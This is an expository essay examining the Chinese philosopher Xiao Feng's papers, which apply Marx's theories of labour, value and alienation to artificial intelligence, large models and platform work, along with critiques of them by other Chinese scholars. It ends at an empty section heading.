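# Xiao Feng on artificial intelligence, intelligent labour and Marx's theory of labour

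## Xiao Feng's papers and the ideas they take from Marx

Xiao Feng (肖峰, born 1956) is a Chinese philosopher of information technology. Since at least 2018 he has published papers in Chinese journals that use Karl Marx's theory of labour to explain how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work. In most of them, he argues that an AI system stores the past work of many people, that private owners use it against those who work with it, and that under common ownership the same system would help free people from compulsory work.

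In 2019 Xiao listed himself as a professor at the School of Marxism of Jiangxi Normal University in Nanchang and at the China Youth University of Political Studies. By 2022 he held posts at Shanghai University and at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou, and in 2024 he gave his affiliation as the School of Marxism at South China University of Technology. He acknowledges three state grants in these papers. One, from the Ministry of Education, paid for philosophical research on AI. The other two, from the National Social Science Fund, were for a theory of knowledge based on the philosophy of information technology and for a philosophy of brain-computer interfaces (devices that link a brain directly to a computer). None of the grants was for research on employment or labour economics, which partly explains how Xiao argues.

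His papers on labour, in order, with the titles in English translation:

- "A philosophical inquiry into the meaning of 'work' in the age of AI" (*Journal of Renmin University of China*, 2018, no. 5). What does "work" mean once machines do much of it, and what is "soft work"? Wang Shuixing (2021), in *“软工作”兴起* ("The rise of 'soft work'"), takes the term from this paper and uses it for work that people do mainly to develop themselves.
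- *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示* ("What the view of machines in *Capital* suggests about the use of AI", *Marxism Studies*, 2019, no. 6). Does Marx's analysis of factory machinery also hold for AI?
- *从机器悖论到智能悖论* ("From the machine paradox to the intelligence paradox", *Marxism Studies*, 2021, no. 7). Why does a technology that could make people richer and freer do the opposite under capitalism?
- Xiao and Du Qiaoling's *人工智能关联的共产主义趋向探析* ("On the tendency towards communism associated with AI", *Journal of South China University of Technology*, social science edition, 2022, no. 1). Does AI push society towards communism?
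- *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* ("The capitalisation of digital technology and the new alienation of labour", *Marxism Studies*, 2022, no. 5). What forms does alienated work take on digital platforms and under digital monitoring?
- *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究* ("Large AI models in the light of Marx's theory of objectified labour", *Marxism Studies*, 2024, no. 4). What kind of thing is a large language model, in Marx's terms?

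### The journal and the evidence

Four of the six papers appeared in *Marxism Studies* (马克思主义研究), a mainstream academic journal in China. The database entry for Xiao's 2024 paper names the Academy of Marxism as publisher and places the journal in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index and on Peking University's list of core journals. The Academy is part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state body, and has its own Communist Party committee. The committee's secretary addressed a seminar for young scholars on "Artificial Intelligence and Socialist Research" in April 2025, according to Marxism Research Network's *The First 2025 Young Scholars Symposium of the Academy of Marxism* (2025).

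In the same journal, Wang's *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* ("Marx's labour theory of value and AI") argues that rejecting Marx's theory of value means rejecting the foundations of classical Marxism, and lists firmer belief in Marxism among the benefits of getting the question right. Yu Tianyu's *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* ("Marx's labour theory of value under the challenge of AI") holds that people who think AI has refuted the theory misunderstand both AI and the theory. Judging from this small sample, the journal's authors debate how Marx applies to AI but assume that he does, so their agreement is weak evidence that he is right.

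These four papers by Xiao interpret texts and add examples. They contain no survey, interviews or statistics of his own, and most of the footnotes in the 2019 paper cite the Chinese edition of Marx and Engels. He uses familiar examples, including chess and Go programs, live-streaming hosts, delivery riders and an American documentary about surveillance. He is sometimes careless with them. For instance, he dates the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion to 1977, but it happened in 1997. The 2021 paper calls growing inequality in the richest capitalist countries strong evidence for his case but gives no figure or source. The 2022 paper links overwork to early deaths among programmers without a citation. These problems don't invalidate a conceptual argument, but his claims about what is happening to workers need support from other sources.

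### Value, living labour and objectified labour

Marx's economics starts from the commodity, something people make to sell. A commodity has a use value, meaning whatever it is good for. It also has a value, which in Marx's theory depends on the socially necessary labour time in it. This is the time the job takes with normal equipment and average skill, so a table is not more valuable because the joiner worked slowly.

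Likewise, the same piece of work has two sides. As concrete labour, joinery and programming are different activities that produce different useful things. As abstract labour, both are just human effort, and they create value only in this respect. Wang recalls that Engels thought English had a word for each side, "work" for the activity that makes useful things and "labour" for the activity that creates value and is measured only by its quantity.

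In Marx's account, workers sell their labour power, the capacity to work for a given time, rather than their labour. The value of labour power is the labour time needed to produce what workers live on. The employer pays for this capacity and uses it for longer than it takes to earn back the wage. The value that workers create in the extra time is surplus value, which goes to the employer. Cheng Meng (2026), in *劳动力商品化与智能时代的“知识价值论”批判* ("The commodification of labour power and a critique of the 'theory of knowledge value' in the intelligent era"), restates Marx's conclusion that the exchange of wages for labour power looks like a deal between equals, and that this appearance hides the exploitation.

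Xiao's 2024 paper accounts for machines through the distinction between living and objectified labour, which it explains at length. Living labour is work that somebody is doing now, while objectified labour is past work that now exists as a thing, such as a table, a loom or a stretch of code. Marx describes the change from one to the other as a passage from motion to rest. When the finished thing goes back into production as a tool or material, he also calls it dead labour. It cannot add value, and it passes on the value it already has only when a living worker puts it to use.

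A small sum shows how this works. Suppose a machine took 2,000 hours to build and lasts for 1,000 products, so that each product uses up 2 hours' worth of it. If each product also takes 6 hours of present work, it holds

6 + 2 = 8 hours of value,

of which 6 are new. The other 2 existed before the shift began. Now suppose that the wage for those 6 hours buys goods that take 3 hours to make. The worker has replaced the wage after 3 hours, and the remaining 3 are surplus value.

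Marx argues, and Xiao repeats, that although machines create no value, owners spend money on them because machinery shortens the part of the day in which workers earn their own wage and so lengthens the part in which they work for nothing. If better machines across the economy reduce the labour needed to produce a worker's daily necessities from 3 hours to 2, the same 6-hour shift yields 4 hours of surplus value instead of 3.

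AI challenges this theory in the extreme case where production needs no present work. If the 6 hours of present work fall to zero, the product holds only the 2 hours that the machine passes on, however clever the machine is. Cheng argues that the source of value is still abstract human labour, including that of researchers and engineers, even though knowledge plays a growing part in creating value. In his view, people who conclude from such cases that knowledge has replaced labour as the source of value confuse these two roles.

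The reply holds under Marx's definitions. But if "value" means human labour time, no factory could count as evidence against the theory, even one with no workers. Most economists outside the Marxist tradition explain prices by supply and demand, without using this concept of value. Anyone can still check the consequences that Xiao and others draw from the theory for jobs, wages and the owners' share of income.

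### The general intellect

In manuscripts of the late 1850s, Marx imagined a future industry that ran mainly on science. He used the term "general intellect" for the knowledge and skill that a whole society has built up, once that knowledge works as a productive force. In Xiao's reading, the term refers above all to knowledge fixed in machinery. Marx writes in the same manuscripts that nature builds no machines and that they are "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand" (translated from the Chinese edition). This phrase matters to Xiao because it implies that machines store thought as well as physical strength, so it is easy to apply to software.

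Two further remarks from the same manuscripts recur in his papers. Marx expects that, as industry develops, the creation of wealth will depend less on hours worked, and that workers will step out of the production process to supervise it. The prediction about wealth is consistent with the labour theory of value as long as one distinguishes wealth from value. A highly automated factory can produce many useful goods (wealth) with very little labour time in each (value). Marx thought that an economy that pays people by the hour could not sustain that gap for ever.

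Xiao and Cheng also discuss who benefits from knowledge. Xiao applies to AI companies Marx's observation that capital does not create science but appropriates it for production. Cheng makes the same point more generally, arguing that knowledge becomes ever more social in its origins while its ownership stays private. He concludes that only public ownership can free the general intellect.

### Alienation

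Marx developed his theory of alienation before his economic theory, in manuscripts he wrote in Paris in 1844 and never finished. Xiao's paper on the new alienation opens with the theory's four aspects.

Workers are alienated from their product, because what they make belongs to somebody else and adds to the wealth that gives their employer power over them. They are alienated from the work itself, because somebody else decides what they do and how fast. Marx adds that people avoid such work like the plague when nothing forces them to do it. The third aspect is alienation from their species-being, Marx's term for what makes humans human. He thought this was making things freely and deliberately, and that working only to eat reduces it to a means of staying alive.

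The last aspect is alienation from other people, and Wang sets out Marx's argument for it. If the product and the activity do not belong to the worker, they must belong to someone else. Neither gods nor nature can own them, so the owner must be another human being. The worker's apparent relation to a thing is therefore a relation to the person who profits.

These ideas are partly about unhappiness at work, since the remark about the plague describes how work feels. But who owns the product doesn't depend on how the worker feels. A programmer who loves her job can still hand over everything she writes to an employer who uses it against her. Xiao relies on this point when he says that people who freely choose to use digital platforms are alienated. Whether one accepts his claim depends largely on whether one thinks ownership and control are enough for alienation, or also wants some sign that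 these people suffer from the arrangement.

### The machine and its capitalist use

In *Capital*, Marx applies the idea of alienation to factory work. He writes that the craftsman uses a tool, whereas the factory worker serves a machine and has to follow its movements. He attributes the harm to the capitalist use of machinery, which lengthens the working day, makes work more intense, subjects people to the forces of nature and turns producers into paupers. Machinery in itself, he argues, shortens working time, makes work lighter, is a human victory over those forces and increases the producers' wealth. Its capitalist use has the opposite effects because an owner who has paid for a machine that can run without stopping gains by running it for as many hours as possible, and the only obstacle is the worker's need for rest.

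On this view, the workers who smashed machines in the early years of industry attacked the wrong target. Marx says they needed time and experience to learn the difference between machinery and capital's use of it. Xiao asks his readers to make the same distinction about AI and to criticise companies' motives for developing and using it. This distinction lets him welcome the technology while condemning the system around it, and nearly everything he goes on to say about jobs and liberation depends on it.

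It is also a causal claim, which one could in principle test by comparing the same machine under private and common ownership. Xiao does not make this comparison, and he describes the socialist use of AI mostly as a prospect, in general terms.

A second difficulty comes from Xiao's own 2019 paper, where he says that factory workers have to adapt to the machine partly because machines are rigid by nature. He says that people who use AI must likewise follow its rules and formats to get anything out of it. His examples are automatic ticket gates and online shopping. Passengers have to follow the same rules at a ticket gate whether the railway is private or public, so at least some of the subordination that Marx and Xiao describe would survive a change of owner.

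## Intelligent labour: is AI a tool, or does it work?

### Artificial physical power

In his 2019 paper, Xiao uses the ticket gate as one example in a longer comparison between AI and factory machinery. Engines took over much of the physical part of human labour power, and Xiao calls this "artificial physical power" (人工体能), by analogy with "artificial intelligence". He treats AI as extending the same process to the mind. People built engines because muscles are weak and cannot keep up an even motion for long, and they built computers because people are slow and make mistakes at calculation and other monotonous work with information.

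Xiao argues that engines and computers work in the same way. A shoemaker, for instance, does all the cutting, stitching and gluing by hand. A factory splits this work into simple movements, gives each one to a machine that repeats it faster than a person could, and combines the results into a shoe. In his view, a computer handles information similarly. The program reduces a hard problem to operations on zeros and ones, the processor runs them at great speed without tiring, and the program assembles the partial answers.

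Xiao reasoned that a machine that owes its strength to doing one simple thing is a specialist, and that the AI of 2019 consisted of specialists in tasks such as translation, image recognition and Go. He concluded that a single device was unlikely to achieve "general" or "super" intelligence. He also thought that AI could not surpass human intelligence as a whole, because people coordinate their abilities and improvise. But he allowed that engineers might combine specialised AI systems into something more rounded, just as a system of machines can nearly match a skilled hand.

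If so, fear of AI repeats the early fear of machines. Factory workers felt inferior when they saw steam power compete with their muscles. Xiao finds the same feeling in the debates that followed when IBM's Watson won a quiz show in 2011 and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He sees no more reason for people to test their memory against a computer's than to test their strength against a machine's, which they no longer do.

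Like Xiao, Hu Minzhong and Wang Manlin (2019) conclude in *人工智能与人的智能* ("Artificial intelligence and human intelligence") that AI cannot fully replace the human mind, and they use the same term for machines that replace muscle. They list imagination, emotion, intuition and tacit knowledge as abilities that AI had barely begun to imitate.

The premise about specialists no longer holds. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can translate, interpret images, write software and prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still do some things better, so AI may not yet have overtaken human ability as a whole. But Xiao claimed that it could not, and he based that claim on the premise about specialists.

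The reasoning also had a gap, since simple parts can form a system with wide abilities, as nerve cells do. Programmers do not split a large model's task into steps beforehand. Engineers train the model on examples, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the output improves. An observer can infer very little about what the trained model can do from the fact that its chip works in zeros and ones.

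Xiao's comparison answers wounded pride better than it answers worry about jobs. When engines replaced muscle, people were still needed for mental work. If a machine also does mental work, people have fewer kinds of work to move into.

### What a large model stores

Xiao returned to the subject after the release of ChatGPT. In his 2024 paper, he describes a large model as the objectified form of intelligent labour, which he also calls "knowledge labour" and which means work with knowledge and information.

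A model is first a product. It contains the past work of the researchers who designed it, the engineers who programmed it, the annotators who labelled its data and the trainers who adjusted its answers. It also depends on the physical work of making its chips. Xiao counts users as builders too, because traces of their activity end up in the model. But a model is also a tool, since people mostly "consume" it by using it to produce something else. Marx described the means of production as an absorber of living labour, and Xiao applies this description both to the text the model takes in and to the ingenuity of the people who build it.

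This is why he calls the model a present-day form of the general intellect. Someone who uses it draws on the stored work of a vast number of people, which he compares to having an army behind them. He says that a model can in principle hold all the knowledge that humanity has created. In support, he quotes the computer scientist Peter Denning on the expectation that models will soon contain all the knowledge freely available online. But Denning is reporting what other people expect, in an article titled "The Smallness of Large Language Models". Much knowledge never reaches the internet, including the tacit knowledge on Hu and Wang Manlin's list.

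The account also fits some systems better than others. Hu and Wang Manlin describe the famous Go match as a contest between one champion and a team of millions of Go masters, which anticipates Xiao's idea of stored collective work. But AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go only by playing against itself. The past labour in that program came from programmers and chip makers, and Go masters contributed almost nothing beyond the rules. The more developers train a model on machine-generated data, the less it resembles a store of what people once wrote.

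### Four changes to Marx's concept

Xiao thinks that large models enrich the theory of objectified labour in four ways:

- From product to service. Marx's usual examples are things, such as yarn or a table. Users of a large model pay for answers, and they neither own nor care about the machines that produce them.
- From material to digital form. Labour used to end up in an object, and now it ends up in code and data, which people can copy and use in many places at once. Xiao concedes that data are also material in a broad sense.
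- From static to self-improving. A trained model is at rest, like any finished work, in that its parameters are fixed, but Xiao says that it goes on learning, corrects itself and shows abilities that its makers did not expect.
- From a sharp line to a blurred one. When a person and a model write a text together, it becomes hard to say which part is present work and which part is past work.

The shifts to services and to digital form do not change the theory of value much. A company that sells access to a model resembles one that rents out a machine, and code is still the product of somebody's past work. Self-improvement matters more, because AI that develops by itself would no longer be dead labour in Marx's sense.

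Xiao overstates the case when he says that a model improves through "self-supervised learning" without outside supervision. In this training method, the model predicts missing parts of existing text, so nobody has to label each example. Engineers still choose the data, start the training and decide when to stop. An ordinary chatbot also doesn't change its parameters after each conversation, and usually improves when its developer releases a new version. Xiao partly corrects himself in his conclusion, where he says that this "self-evolution" takes place in use and never wholly apart from people.

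### One prompt, from question to training data

Suppose a history teacher asks a model for a lesson on the French Revolution. On Xiao's account, the teacher's question is living labour. So is the context she supplies, such as the pupils' age and the lesson's length, because different instructions would have produced a different text.

Her request puts the stored labour to work, and the model drafts a plan. It may also suggest further questions, which Xiao takes as a sign that it is more than a passive instrument. The teacher notices an invented quotation, deletes it and asks for a simpler explanation of the tax system, so the final plan is a joint product of teacher and model. Xiao regards such checking as indispensable living labour, since models make things up.

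If the developer then uses the conversation for training, the teacher's corrections become part of the next version of the model. Her living labour turns into objectified labour, which another teacher will later set in motion. Wen Xu (2025), in *对象化数智劳动* ("Objectified digital-intelligent labour"), describes the same cycle, in which "training data" turn into "generated data" that can serve as training data again. Wen quotes Xiao's 2024 paper with approval and builds on it.

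The loop closes only if the developer trains on the conversation, which depends on company policy and often on the user's settings. The blur may also be less deep than Xiao suggests. A record of the conversation shows who wrote which words, though not how much each side contributed to the quality of the result. The same is true when two people write a lesson together, and nobody concludes that the difference between them has disappeared.

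### From tool to "new subject"

In 2019 Xiao wrote that people can understand machines but machines cannot understand people, and that people remain the only subjects in the relationship. In 2024 he reopened the question in *大模型的理解力之争与理解观新叙事* ("The dispute over whether large models understand, and a new account of understanding"). People who deny that models understand point to the models' lack of a body and to how they work, while the other side points to what models can do and how users experience them. Xiao proposes combining the two approaches and letting the meaning of "machine understanding" develop with the technology.

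In his paper on objectified labour, he goes further and says that the flexible answers of current models already exceed the characteristics of dead labour and look more like "silicon-based labour" (硅基劳动). Once a model becomes an agent, a system that pursues goals with some independence, he says one may regard it as a "new subject" (新型主体) that performs living labour. For readers who find this claim too strong, he offers a weaker version, in which the person and the model form a "hybrid subject" and work as one.

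Yet he also keeps the old view. In the same paper, he insists that a model outside human use is a valueless "dead thing" (死物), however much knowledge it contains. He quotes an earlier article, from 2023, in which Wen says that ChatGPT would be mere code without digital workers to monitor and maintain it.

These statements are hard to combine. A model that nobody uses produces nothing, but the same is true of a worker whom nobody employs, and no Marxist would call that worker a dead thing. Xiao needs the stronger claim that the purpose of the work always comes from a person. AI agents can now work for hours on a single instruction, so the human part of the work may be very small, though a person has usually still set the goal.

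Chinese philosophers still disagree about which side to stress. Liu Fangxi (2025), in *自动社会机械大脑* ("The automatic social mechanical brain"), compares AI with writing, which also stores social knowledge. Unlike writing, AI generates output automatically, but Liu holds that it is still the social intelligence of human beings and that treating it as a non-human power is a mistake. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI and an ontological inquiry"), rejects the view that AI is a steadily improving tool and sees a break where the tool becomes an agent. In 2019 Xiao was firmly on Liu's side. His later position combines elements of both views, though Liu's category of an automatic but still human instrument would explain most of Xiao's examples without positing a new subject.

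### Does the model create value?

In Marx's theory, only living labour creates new value, so if an AI model can perform living labour, it should be able to create value. Xiao neither draws nor rejects this conclusion.

Whether a model counts as a tool or a worker changes the value of the product in the earlier example, which had 2 hours of stored labour and 6 hours of present work, with a wage worth half of the time worked. Suppose a model does what used to take people 5 of those 6 hours, and its training, chips and electricity take 2 hours of labour per product. If the model is a tool, it passes on these 2 hours and adds no new value. If it is a worker, its work counts as 5 hours of new value and the 2 hours of upkeep take the place of a wage. They are then left out of the total, because Marx does not add the wage to the value that a worker creates.

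| Case | Stored hours passed on | People's hours | Model's hours | Total value | Surplus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sum, no model | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Model as tool, some human work | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Model as worker, some human work | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Model as tool, no human work | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model as worker, no human work | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The product is the same in every row. If the model is a tool, automation destroys the source of surplus value, but if it is a worker, automation gives the owner an exceptionally profitable employee. When many people use one model, the tool reading leaves very little labour in each answer. If the model took 10 million hours of work to build and answers 10 billion questions, each answer carries 3.6 seconds of that work.

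Most of Xiao's colleagues regard AI as a tool. Wang Shuixing's 2021 paper starts with a lawsuit in which a Shenzhen court treated an AI-generated article as a work under copyright law and ordered a Shanghai company to pay Tencent 1,500 yuan for copying it. Wang reads the ruling as protecting the program's owner, not as making the program a creator of value. In Wang's view, AI gets its purposes and data from people and gradually passes on its own value until its owner scraps it. Wang cites two of Xiao's 2019 papers to support this position.

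The argument from origins is not decisive, because human workers also learn their skills from others and take instructions from an employer, and Marx still credits them with the value they create. Wang also asks who would buy the goods if machines did all the work and consumed nothing. A lack of buyers would be a serious problem for sellers, but it doesn't settle who created the value of the goods.

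Wang remarks, more usefully, that commodity exchange is really an exchange of labour between the people who produce the commodities. On this view value is a social relation, and activity alone is not enough to create it. A plough horse is alive and works hard, but Marx counts working animals among the means of production. A model could likewise do something that looks like living labour and create no value, because it does not sell its labour power or live on a wage. Xiao could use this argument to avoid the contradiction if he separated living labour as an activity from living labour as the source of value. The answer would then depend on law and custom. If a society let AI systems own property and hire themselves out, their status in the theory would need to be reconsidered.

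Yu Tianyu's 2025 paper, which cites Wang but not Xiao, states the problem in Marx's terms. Capitalists spend part of their money on constant capital, such as machines and materials, and the rest on variable capital, which buys labour power. If AI eliminates variable capital and the owner still makes a profit, the new value must come either from selling goods above their value or from the AI itself, and Marx's theory allows neither. Yu replies that the problem rests on a false assumption, because AI has only changed the concrete form of the work, from making things to managing and directing the systems that make them. When that work disappears from one workplace, abstract labour continues in society as a whole.

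Wen likewise holds that creating value still depends on human labour in general, even where a model replaces some workers. Wen's later paper, *从大工业到大模型* ("From large industry to large models", 2025), divides the model into fixed capital (its core architecture) and circulating capital (the data that flow through it). Wen calls the high added value of AI products deceptive, because it combines old value from the model with new value from the people who work with it. The abstract does not mention Xiao.

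None of these papers replies to Xiao's suggestion of a new subject. Their shared position is consistent, but like Cheng's, it mostly follows from defining value as human labour. The question is also hard to settle from prices. If AI services become cheaper as they need less human work, that fits the tool rows of the table, but competition between suppliers would also lower prices.

### The unmanned factory

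In his 2021 paper, Xiao responds to the example of the factory without workers by arguing that only direct production has become unmanned. Production as a whole now also includes research, design, monitoring and repair, and the people who do these jobs belong to what Marx called the collective worker, everyone whose combined work makes the product. Xiao says that more people come to do these jobs and that their unpaid surplus labour becomes the main source of surplus value. Some technology companies contract out all direct production and keep only research and design.

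Wang had made a similar point in the same journal two issues earlier, arguing that the shop floor may be empty but engineers fill the control centre and the research department. Wang and Xiao both worked at the School of Marxism of Jiangxi Normal University at the time, and Xiao's 2024 article lists Wang's paper in its references. Their agreement therefore looks more like a view shared by colleagues than two independent findings.

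The argument shows that an empty hall can still involve human labour, but not that the amount of labour stays the same. If 100 people leave the production line and 30 others of equal skill maintain the robots, new value in Marx's sense still falls by 70 per cent. Marxists can reply that an hour of skilled work counts for several hours of simple work, but Xiao says that the value researchers create is difficult to estimate. He also gives no figures for how many people moved. Contracting out is a poor example too, because it moves the manual work to another company without removing it.

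Since 2021, AI has also begun to do the jobs that Xiao expected workers to move into. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. People still direct and check this work, but workers can't keep moving to other parts of the production process indefinitely if machines take over those parts too.

Yu has a different defence, which works even for a company with no employees. Suppose two firms each invest 100. One has no workers, and the other's workers create 20 of surplus value. Investors prefer the higher return, so capital moves and prices shift until both firms earn 10. The firm without workers makes its profit from surplus value that the other firm's workers created. A profitable unmanned factory is therefore not evidence against Marx's theory, although the theory implies that profits will eventually shrink relative to investment as such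 factories spread.

Yu then considers artificial general intelligence that can replace people in every kind of production and even develop itself. Firms would have no human labour left from which to draw surplus value. Yu argues that capital would be selling goods to itself, that commodity exchange and capitalism would collapse, and that the labour theory of value would have completed its historical task. The theory would then have nothing left to measure, but that alone does not mean that exchange and capitalism would collapse. Owners could still consume, build more machines and trade land, energy and computing power with one another, and Yu does not explain why such an economy could not last.

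## Digital labour and the new forms of alienation

### From the machine paradox to the intelligence paradox

Xiao's account of the unmanned factory is part of a larger argument about how capitalism changes with AI. His 2021 paper starts from Marx's contrast between machinery and its capitalist use, which Xiao calls the machine paradox. He uses "paradox" to mean a social process whose result is the opposite of what its cause should have produced.

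The intelligence paradox adds information to the same pattern. Xiao divides it into five pairs:

- Information shared or monopolised. Raw materials run down with use, but information becomes more useful as more people share it. Companies restrict access so that they can charge for it, and the public loses control of data that it created. Xiao's example is Aaron Swartz, an American programmer who downloaded about 4.8 million papers from a database of academic journals. He faced up to 35 years in prison and killed himself in 2013, aged 26.
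- Intelligence or dullness. AI could make people cleverer, but workers whom it replaces lose the place where they used their minds. Those who stay may only have to press buttons, so their other abilities decay while the machine gets upgrades.
- Lighter or heavier work. AI shortens many tasks, but Xiao counts time online after work as labour too, because it produces data. He adds that data annotators and content moderators work extremely long hours.
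- Wealth or poverty. Most people receive a little of the new wealth and the owners of the technology receive far more, so the majority become poorer in relative terms.
- Liberation or servitude. Workers could move from operating machines to supervising them, and use the time they gain to learn. Instead, employers monitor them with headbands that measure attention and gates that record their presence, and after work they cannot put down their phones.

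Common ownership would not by itself remove a difficulty in the first pair. Xiao concedes that without some legal monopoly people would produce too little information, because they could not earn enough from it. A socialist society would need another way to pay them, and he doesn't describe one. Swartz's case is also an awkward example of capital's greed, because a non-profit organisation runs the database, JSTOR. Swartz never released the papers, although Xiao says he put them on his own website.

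The second and third pairs do not fit together well. Xiao says that people whom AI replaces lose labour completely. But if browsing and gaming are labour, they still work whenever they go online.

Liu Haijun (2021) set out a similar list in the next issue of the same journal, in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("AI's role in civilisation and the paradoxes of its development"). In Liu's version, free time turns into unemployment, greater wealth into greater inequality, and human mastery into subjection to things. Liu also blames private ownership and proposes public ownership as the remedy. Both authors derive their lists from Marx's passages on machinery, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the lists are true.

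### What capital takes

Xiao sees three kinds of appropriation behind the five pairs, each added to the one before. The first is the appropriation of natural forces. Anyone can feel the heat of a fire, but only someone rich enough to buy a steam engine can use heat to drive a factory. The second is the appropriation of scientific knowledge, which the owner of an algorithm can use repeatedly without paying for it again, much as a mill owner uses a river. The third is the appropriation of data, which platforms collect from their users without paying them.

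According to Xiao, exploitation therefore spreads in time and space. The internet becomes a "factory without walls" (author's translation), which draws in people who have no employer and keeps operating after the working day ends.

The labour also becomes willing. A platform offers something useful or entertaining, and people who think they are enjoying a free service supply it with data without pay. Xiao includes delivery riders, although they work for money. The platform measures how fast they deliver and uses the data to raise the standard for everyone, so working harder leads to higher demands on them.

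Finally, exploitation becomes hard to notice because people who buy a smartphone seem to own their means of production, whereas factory workers could see that the machines belonged to somebody else. Xiao argues that smartphone buyers own only the shell, while companies keep the chip designs, the operating system and the computing power that extracts value from their data. He adds that factory workers could at least leave the assembly line, while the digital one occupies people's attention for as long as they are awake.

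This part of the argument is hard to test because users' complaints and their contentment both count as evidence that platforms exploit them. Contentment is taken to mean that the exploitation is well hidden. That leaves ownership of the platform and its proceeds as Xiao's only criterion for exploitation.

### Four kinds of alienated labour

In his 2022 paper, Xiao sorts the new forms of alienation by technology. He matches platforms, automated production, digital media and monitoring equipment each with one kind of labour.

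Platforms produce "emotional labour for sale" (售卖性情感劳动). In 1983 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described emotional labour as managing one's expressions in public for a wage. Xiao applies this to live-streaming hosts, who hide their own feelings and perform the ones viewers want, in return for tips and pay from the platform. He thinks the viewers work too, because their chatting generates traffic. Emotional labour was sold long before there were platforms, and Hochschild's best-known example was flight attendants. In Xiao's example, software now also measures the performance and sells it as a digital commodity.

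Automated production leads to "self-driven forced labour" (主动性受迫劳动). Workers who supervise a system have more freedom than workers who serve a machine. But they know that the system could replace them, so they volunteer for longer hours and harder tasks, and the strain moves from the body to the mind. Wang Haiwen and Zhu Yunhao (2024) use almost the same term in *人工智能时代劳动异化的新征候及其规避之径* ("New symptoms of alienated labour in the age of AI and how to avoid them"). The label fits when workers face an identifiable penalty for refusing. A programmer who stays late because she enjoys the problem, and would lose nothing by going home, is not being forced. Xiao does not explain how to distinguish her from a colleague who stays out of fear.

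Digital media produce "unpaid labour through consumption" (消费性免费劳动). The idea comes from media theorists who argued that watching is a form of work because broadcasters sell their audience's attention to advertisers. Xiao cites Eran Fisher, who applied it to social networks and asked how less alienation could create more exploitation. Xiao says that leisure creates surplus value only if both the platform processes the resulting data and uses them in production, and people watch for longer than it takes to cover the cost of the programme.

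Suppose someone watches videos for 60 minutes, and the advertising in the first 20 pays for making them. The other 40 minutes are then the equivalent of unpaid overtime, and the rate of exploitation is

40 / 20 = 200 per cent.

But Xiao also says in this paper that the exploitation of users tends towards infinity, because they receive little or nothing in return. The two statements conflict. If the videos count as the viewer's pay, the rate of exploitation is finite. If they do not, the first 20 minutes are also unpaid, and the second condition has no purpose.

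The last kind is "labour under total surveillance" (全景性透明劳动). Attendance software, live location tracking and messages after hours do the job of the factory overseer. Platforms also track people in their leisure time, to predict and steer what they do. Xiao distinguishes this from a state's surveillance of particular individuals, because the companies aim to sell information. Zheng Guanghuai and Fan Yijie's *從確立規範到常態規範* ("From normation to normalization", 2021) reaches a bleaker conclusion about the workplace. It argues that older forms of discipline assumed a worker with a will of her own, and that surveillance capitalism is gradually turning workers into objects.

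The four kinds overlap, since a rider who smiles for a good rating, takes extra orders and carries a phone that reports his position fits three of them. They also put people with very different economic positions under one heading. A live-streaming host earns an income, while somebody watching videos does not, and Marxists disagree about whether the viewer is working.

### Do platform users produce surplus value?

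Xiao argues that data have become a central input to production, and that people make data by clicking, searching, chatting and playing. The platform sells the data or uses them to sell other things, and it pays the users nothing. On this view, the users' activity is living labour, and the platform takes everything this labour produces. Xiao borrows the concept of digital labour from the media theorist Christian Fuchs, who applies it to everything from programming to users' time online.

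In *当代西方左翼学者视域中的数字商品、数字劳动和数字资本* ("Digital commodities, digital labour and digital capital in the view of contemporary Western left-wing scholars"), Xu Yanru (2025) argues that Fuchs and others stretch Marx's terms too far. Xu does not mention Xiao, but the objections apply to him.

The first objection is that raw data are not a commodity in Marx's sense. The traces people leave online are mostly a by-product of other activities, and they are disordered and of little use. They become a commodity only after paid workers clean, sort and analyse them.

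Xu then considers whether the activity is productive labour, which under capitalism means wage labour that produces surplus value. Paid data workers work to exchange their labour for money, and they add new value, whereas users want the thing itself, such as a purchase or a game. Users' activity may be indispensable to the platform, but Xu holds that it neither creates nor transfers value.

The argument about purpose is weak, since a musician who plays for pleasure can still make a profit for the concert hall that employs her. Xu's point about wage labour is stronger. Marx said that a singer who sings on her own account is not a productive worker but becomes one when an entrepreneur hires her to make money from her singing, though the song may be the same.

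AI training offers a close parallel. The University of Washington's *The Invisible Labor of AI* (2026) lists comparing answers and ranking them in pairs among the jobs of the data workers behind AI systems. A chatbot user who marks one answer as better than another does much the same thing. By Xu's test, the data worker produces surplus value and the user does not, because only the data worker has sold labour power to a company. Wen Xu's paper on digital-intelligent labour instead treats people's exchanges with large models as labour that digital capital consumes.

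Suppose 1,000 people each spend an hour on a platform, and its paid staff need 10 hours to turn the records into targeted advertising. The advertising contains 1,010 hours of labour if all the users' time counts, but only 10 if Xu is right. The company's income is the same either way, so its accounts don't show which total is correct.

Xu explains the profits of advertising platforms by classing the platforms as commercial capital. Like a merchant, the platform helps other companies sell their goods and receives part of the surplus value that those companies' workers created. On this account, a platform with few employees can be very profitable even if its users do not work for it.

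Xu is less consistent about raw data, writing in one passage that they have no value before anyone processes them and in another that they pass old value on to the finished product. It would be simpler to compare raw data to fish in the sea, which in Marx's theory are useful but have no value until somebody works to catch them. A company that takes data without paying for them may gain a great deal, and people may reasonably object, even if nobody has performed unpaid labour.

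Xu has the better reading of Marx on this question. Xiao can still argue that platforms take something from their users on unfair terms, but that complaint is about property and privacy, and it needs a different argument from the one about the unpaid part of the working day.

Xu's criticism does not undermine Xiao's argument about delivery riders. Many riders have no formal employment contract, but Xu regards the contract as only the outward form of an economic relation. The platform controls the work and profits from it. It pays riders per order, not for waiting time, and adjusts their number by season and hour. Xu concludes that riders and other gig workers are in effect wage workers.

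### Capital or technology?

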